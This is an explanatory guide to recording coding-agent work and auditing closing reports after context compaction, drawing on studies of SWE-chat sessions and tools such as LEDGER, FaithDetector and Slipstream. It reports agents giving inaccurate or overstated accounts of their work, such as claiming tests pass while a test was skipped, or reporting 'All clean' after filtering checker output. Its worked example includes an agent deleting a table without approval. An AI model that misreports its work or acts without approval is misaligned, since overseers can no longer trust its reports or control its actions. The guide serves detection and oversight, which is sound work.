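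The agents did especially poorly when asked what a value had been before or how many times it had changed, even with the full history available. For committed changes, an owner who wants to know how many times the agent changed the date code can get a better answer from `git log -p dates.py` than from the agent.

At session 30, Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that maintained the memory. The new model brought most rewritten memories towards its own usual level. When the agent managed its own notes, switching from one GPT model to another raised the loss of stored facts by 18 percentage points, and switching the other way reduced it by 21. A project that moves to a cheaper model halfway through may therefore lose notes that the first model had kept. If the agent commits its progress file along with the code, the owner can compare the versions from before and after the switch and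 recover whatever the new model removed.

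## Keeping a lasting record and checking the agent's report against it

Notes and commits survive compaction and the move to a fresh context window, but they contain only what the agent wrote down or saved. Checking the agent's final report requires other records too, and someone has to arrange for most of them before the work begins. They are worth arranging even for jobs that fit in one context window, because agents often misreport work that is still in their context.

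### How often closing reports are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, with the conversation and tool records that came before each one. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning it was false or went further than the records supported. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more such claims.

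They also classified 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted to after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing useful work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but the user was waiting on a different copy of the project. Another reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to one line, which gave only the number of files checked. The shop agent's "the tests pass" is the same kind of overstatement.

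The previous study counted errors in reports but not omissions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined omissions by matching closing messages to the log of tool calls in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A report doesn't need to list every action, but only about 5% of the claims were about something the agent had not done, and any mention of a skipped test would fall in that group.

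Agents' reports were also skewed towards their plans. When an agent had abandoned most of its plan, the sequence of actions in its report usually matched the plan better than the log, whereas the reports of agents that had followed their plans matched the log at least as well as they matched the plan. A report that agrees with the plan is therefore not evidence that the agent carried the plan out. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show which step a report got wrong.

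Neither study separates sessions with a compaction from the rest, and no published study appears to have compared closing reports with transcripts after compaction. The closest measure comes from Chen and colleagues, who coded how often agents in CompAct-Bench bypassed unfinished work or claimed to have completed it after compaction, but did not check closing reports. In *TraceLab*, fewer than one session in ten had a compaction. If SWE-chat is similar, most of the unfaithful reports came from agents that still had their whole history. Compaction probably adds omissions, but avoiding it would not make reports reliable.

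### The procedure and what it costs

| Step | When | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness records commands, file changes and test results | Throughout the job | Half a megabyte per thousand events, plus the outputs |
| 2. The agent logs skipped steps, failed attempts and assumptions | As each one occurs | One tool call and about 120 tokens per entry |
| 3. The harness copies the transcript | Before each compaction and at the end | About four megabytes per million tokens |
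| 4. The agent writes its report from these records | At the end | About 2,400 tokens to read 20 log entries, plus any records it reopens |
| 5. A person checks the report | Before relying on it | Minutes for the claims that matter most, hours for a full audit |

The storage figure for events comes from *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which uses 512 bytes per event as an illustration. That is enough for a command, a time and an identifier, but a long test output needs its own file. The token figures are estimates based on the sample log entry below, and the transcript figure assumes about four characters per token. The record therefore takes up little storage, and most of the burden is the time spent reading it.

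### Recording events automatically

Some harnesses let users attach *hooks*, scripts that run at set moments. Anthropic lists hooks in Claude Code for the start and end of a session, before and after each tool call, and before and after compaction. Its guide, *Claude Code power user customization*, suggests using the hook after each tool call to log all file changes. The harness runs the script every time, so this record doesn't depend on the agent remembering to keep it.

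A logging hook records only uses of the tools it covers. The guide's example hook, which tidies up code, runs after the two file-editing tools, Write and Edit. A logging hook with the same filter in the shop migration would record the rewrite of dates.py but miss `git restore dates.py`, which the agent ran on the command line. It would also miss every test run and any table the agent deleted with a database command. The hook should therefore also cover the command-line tool and save each command with its output.

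Each event also needs a session identifier and a call number. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logs of isolated calls from logs that link the events of one run. A reader needs those links to trace a claim back through the work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends storing an approval identifier with each action. The owner could then see whether anyone had approved deleting the old orders table.

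The record should be append-only, so that new entries go at the end and nobody edits the old ones. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system that works this way and reconstructs its current state by replaying the log from the stored files. A harness can make changes easier to detect by including in each entry a hash, which is a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The agent should not have permission to write to the record.

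Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a review tool for Codex that records events through hooks. Hooks may not capture every kind of tool call, so the tool also copies the full transcript and treats the copy as the authoritative record. It lists any transcript entries it doesn't recognise instead of silently dropping them.

LEDGER then has a model link each claim in the report to the commands, files and checks behind it. In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its final status mentioned one passing test run, but the trace contained two. The first had tested the function's main behaviour, and the second followed a later repair to how it handled missing data. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which part. The model can make incorrect links, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records available beside them. They demonstrate the tool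 on two tasks but do not measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

Ordinary code may be enough to detect skipped tests. A script can flag any test command that excludes a file, or any run with fewer tests than the one before. That would catch the refund test even if the agent never mentioned it, but no such script could find the guess about dates.

### What the agent has to write down itself

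Reasons, doubts and abandoned ideas enter the record only if the agent states them. A *work log* is a file outside the context to which the agent adds such events as they happen, and which it never rewrites. In the shop migration, the entry for the refund test might look like this:

```
No. 7   SKIPPED STEP   11 May 2026, 09:41
What:      Left tests/test_refunds.py out of the test run
Why:       The test needs the payment service, which I cannot reach
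Evidence:  Session 4f2a, call 118 (error), call 121 (command used)
Effect:    "All tests pass" does not cover refunds
To settle: Run the test where the payment service is available
```

The evidence line lets a reader go straight to two places in the transcript instead of searching thousands of lines. The effect line links the skipped test to the later claim it limits. An entry for the supplier's dates would have the same fields and would list the supplier's own description of the file as the way to settle the question.

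When the agent writes an entry matters more than the entry's exact format, because an error message that is in its context at 09:41 probably won't be there two compactions later. A hook that runs after each compaction can mark the compaction in the automatic record, so a reader can tell whether the agent wrote an entry while it could still see the event.

The instruction to keep the log is a standing instruction, so it belongs in a file that the harness reloads. It should require an entry whenever the agent leaves out a requested step, gives up on an approach, or chooses between readings of something unclear. With only a general request to note anything important, the agent has to decide what is important, which is the same difficulty the compactor has.

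If an entry turns out to be wrong, the agent should add a new one that gives the old entry's number and the reason for the change. The reader can then see what the agent believed during the work and what it found out later.

### Why the log is still testimony

A lasting work log can still be inaccurate. In one case Yang and colleagues studied, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the total had risen from six to 14, when the directory contained ten. The wrong total was also in a project file, STATE.md, where later sessions could have read it. It stayed there until the user asked about the jump and the agent corrected it.

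The log also contains only what the agent noticed, so the agent may have made assumptions even if it listed none.

A reader can use the pointers to check part of an entry. Call 121 shows whether the command left out the refund test, and call 118 shows whether the payment service was unreachable. Neither call shows that the agent skipped the test because the service was unreachable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. The reader should therefore treat the reason as the agent's explanation and check the event in the automatic record.

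The harness's record and the agent's log should be separate files. If they disagree about whether a test ran, the harness's record is the better evidence, as long as its hook covers the tool that runs the test.

### Preserving a transcript that someone can open

The same Anthropic guide includes an example hook that backs up the transcript before an automatic compaction. A second copy at the end of the session preserves the work done since then. Both should go to a folder that the harness's deletion schedule doesn't cover. They may contain passwords, customer data or other private material, so the owner has to decide who can read them and when to delete them.

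A product may state that the history is available but fail to provide it. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a chat of more than six thousand messages with Claude models, in which the user had been playing a thriller game since August 2026. The app compacted the chat at least six times. After each of the first four compactions, a message from the app said the model could open a transcript file containing the full conversation.

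After the compaction on 29 September, the model was missing events from a few scenes earlier and guessed one of them wrong. The transcript file now began at that compaction. The model then tried a tool that reads past chats. According to the model, the tool returned a message that the content was redacted because a safety classifier had flagged the chat. In the end, EshAlora retold the important events, and the model wrote them down.

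The user could still read an export of the chat's data, so at least part of the history existed outside the model's reach. EshAlora doesn't know why the transcript was cut short, but the flag or a change to the app that month may have caused it. In a second chat, which had no flag and was first compacted after that change, the transcript still went back to the first message. This is one user's account of a game, and the wording of the tool's message comes from the models' quotes. It is still a good reason to keep a copy outside the product and to test access after the first compaction by asking the agent to open the transcript and quote the chat's first message.

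A transcript can also go unread even when it is accessible. In the experiment described earlier, saving the full history to disk didn't raise agents' scores. People have a similar problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which people found plain lists of agent actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. They also cite interviews with 17 developers, who relied on spot checks instead of full reviews. A work log with call numbers can at least direct those spot checks to where something went wrong.

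### Writing the closing report from the records

Before it writes the report, the agent should open the work log and the automatic record instead of relying on its context. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim about finished work name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. For the shop, the result could be quite short:

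```
Done:     Supplier orders imported into the new database (call 164).
Tests:    Every test in the last run passed (call 171).
          The refund test was not in that run (log 7).
Dropped:  New date code, because it broke another import (log 8).
Assumed:  The supplier puts the day first. Nobody has checked (log 9).
Deleted:  Old orders table (call 158). I found no approval for this.
Unknown:  Whether I skipped anything before call 41, when the log starts.
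```

The last line matters because, if the log starts late or has a gap, the agent can truthfully say only that no skipped steps were logged, not that no steps were skipped. The report should also state which records the agent opened, since it may have written some lines from its summary instead.

Too many doubts can also make a report useless. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported that seven parts of an application had received a new help text, when one of them, a chart button, had not. A good correction keeps the other six and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also discard the correct information about those six. "Unknown" should therefore refer to something specific that a reader could check.

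### Checking the report in both directions

The reader can start from the claims in the report and look for their evidence. Checking all of them takes too long for most jobs, so Yang and colleagues advise concentrating on those that decide whether to accept, merge or deploy the work. This table adapts their questions to the shop:

| Claim | Question | What to open |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests pass" | Which tests ran, and under what conditions? | The last test command and its full output |
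| "All the supplier's orders are in the new database" | Does the record show this number, counted in the same way? | The supplier's file and a fresh count from the database |
| "The date fix is live" | Does the evidence belong to the version now in use? | The commit and the version that the shop is running |
| "The import failed because of the new date code" | What rules out other causes? | The error, and a run with only that code changed |

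Asking which version a check tested can reveal errors in reports that seem well supported. In another of their cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version.

Checking the report's claims against the records can't reveal a step that the report doesn't mention. The reader also has to start from the records and look for the matching line in the report. The shop's owner would look up the log entries, failed commands, deletions, messages to outsiders and test commands that excluded something. This would reveal an unreported deletion even if every statement in the report were true.

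A language model can do some of this checking, but the results depend heavily on the method. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the earlier records and guidance based on their categories of false claims. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

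Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with a model that judged whether the log supported a claim. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 37 of the 63 that a person had judged unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. These errors are a reason to check by hand some of the claims a model accepts, as well as those it flags. FaithDetector also starts from the claims in a report, so it isn't designed to find events that the report omits.

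Problems left until a user notices them also take time to resolve. Once a user had challenged a false claim in SWE-chat, dealing with it took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, with averages of 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. These times exclude the pauses between the agent's reply and the user's next message, and they cover only problems that users noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.6% of the episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and that share was growing. This figure also leaves out problems nobody noticed, since an owner who never learns about the refund test can't object to it.

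### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

The steps so far catch errors at the end of a job. A harness can also test each summary as soon as it is written, before the agent does more work based on it. Once the summary has replaced the history, the agent's next steps follow from the summary, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, solve this by letting the agent work on while the compactor writes. Both start from the same full history. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps without seeing it, on average 2.1 in web searches and 3.7 in coding tasks. A judge model then compares the summary with those steps and gives two scores from 0 to 10:

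- Plan: do the open items in the summary match what the agent went on to do?
- Information: does the summary contain the facts that the agent used in those steps?

Slipstream accepts the summary if the average of the two scores is at least 7. Otherwise, the harness briefly pauses the agent and uses the judge's diagnosis to repair the summary. The agent then continues from the summary and the exact text of its latest steps.

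The researchers compared this with ordinary compaction, in which the agent waits for the summary and always uses it. They tested two open models, each at three compaction thresholds. The table shows the range of success rates across the thresholds.

| Model and task | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, coding | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% | 6.4–8.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, coding | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% | 2.6–6.6 |
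| Qwen3.5-9B, search | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% | 2.7–4.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, search | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% | 1.3–3.4 |

Slipstream also finished tasks 11% to 40% faster, because the agent no longer had to wait for the compactor. In coding tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, removing the judge but keeping the parallel work preserved most of the time saving, but the success rate fell back to about the level of ordinary compaction, so the judge was responsible for the better results. The judge didn't have to be a strong model, since two smaller ones kept most of the gain. It rejected only 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries in search tasks and 5.4% to 8.5% in coding tasks, but a task can include several compactions, so rejections can affect a larger share of tasks.

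The paper gives no margins of error for these success rates, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. The coding tests also used fairly weak models and compacted their history at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, much earlier than most products do. The gains may be smaller for a strong model that compacts its history only twice in a day.

Slipstream's short window works because errors that affect the task tend to appear quickly. In search, every error that changed the agent's behaviour did so within two steps, and in coding 88% did so within three. But the judge sees only the summary and the latest steps. If the shop's agent spends those steps importing orders, nothing in them depends on the refund test, so a summary that omits the test can get full marks. The same is true of a summary that omits the abandoned date rewrite, or the rule about deletions if the agent has nothing to delete then.

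Averaging the two scores also allows a summary to pass when it lacks some key information the agent relied on. Under the judge's instructions, such a summary gets an information score of 4 to 6. With an information score of 4 and a plan score of 10, it averages 7 and passes.

A harness could use the same window to protect the record. While the agent still has its full history, the harness could prompt it to list what it has skipped, tried and assumed since the last boundary, save the list to the work log, and compare the summary with it. This would take one extra response per boundary. Nobody appears to have tested it, and the list would still be the agent's own account of its work.

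### Auditing a summary: an example with 40 events

An owner who uses the same harness regularly can find out what its summaries tend to lose by adapting the item-by-item check from CompAct-Bench. In that check, a model listed the items before it saw any summary, so the summary couldn't influence the list. The model had to quote the text behind its judgements, and a program checked that the quotes were genuine. Information didn't count as preserved just because the agent might recover it from its files.

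For an audit of the record, the list has to contain what a reader of the report would ask about, not what the agent needs to continue. A guess that the summary presents as a fact should count as distorted, and so as lost. Suppose the shop's owner lists 40 events from the transcript and looks for them in the last summary. These numbers are invented:

| Kind of event | Kept / total | Share kept | 95% interval |
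|---|---|---|---|
| File changes | 11/12 | 92% | 65–99% |
| Test runs | 5/8 | 63% | 31–86% |
| Failed attempts | 1/6 | 17% | 3–56% |
| Assumptions | 2/5 | 40% | 12–77% |
| Skipped steps | 0/3 | 0% | 0–56% |
| User rules | 3/6 | 50% | 19–81% |
| All events | 22/40 | 55% | 40–69% |

Overall retention is 55%, but no record of any skipped step survived. Half of the 22 surviving events are file changes, most of which the owner could have found in version control. Excluding file changes, retention is 11 out of 28, or 39%. The overall figure depends on how many events of each kind the session contained, so the owner should look at the separate rows.

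The rows are small, and the last column shows how much uncertainty that leaves. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard range for a share estimated from a sample. If the summary kept a share *p* of *n* events, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the failed attempts, p is 1/6 and n is 6, which gives 0.297 ± 0.267, or 3% to 56%. For the skipped steps, p is 0, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to

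z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (3 + 3.84) = 56%

A harness that keeps half of all skipped steps could still lose all three in the audit. The audit can't show whether skipped steps are kept less often than failed attempts or assumptions, because their intervals overlap heavily. It does suggest that skipped steps are kept less often than file changes, whose interval starts at 65%.

How many more events the owner needs depends on the question:

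- To show that the harness keeps fewer than 10% of skipped steps, the owner needs 35 in total with none kept, which means 32 more. If the summaries keep even one of them, the number rises.
- To narrow the estimate for failed attempts to about ten points either way, the owner needs 54 in total, or 48 more, if the share stays at one in six. The interval for 9 out of 54 is 9% to 29%.
- To get within ten points for any kind of event, whatever its true share, 93 events of that kind are enough. That means 90 more skipped steps or 87 more failed attempts.

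Collecting 32 more skipped steps would take about 11 similar sessions, at three per session. They should come from different sessions anyway, because events from one session pass through the same few summaries and tend to survive or disappear together. The formula treats each event as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows when all the events come from a single session.

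A log entry takes about 120 tokens, so losing three skips out of three is reason enough for the owner to start logging them, even without a precise loss rate. More data would help the owner choose between two harnesses or two compactors.

The owner can also use the same list to test the closing report, by marking whether each of the 40 events appears in it. Comparing these marks with the earlier ones for the summary shows which missing events the summary had lost and which the agent left out even though the summary contained them. To separate the effect of compaction from ordinary omissions, a researcher could have the same model write a second report from the full transcript, if it fits in the context window, and compare the two reports. Such a study could use existing data, since SWE-chat includes sessions with compactions.
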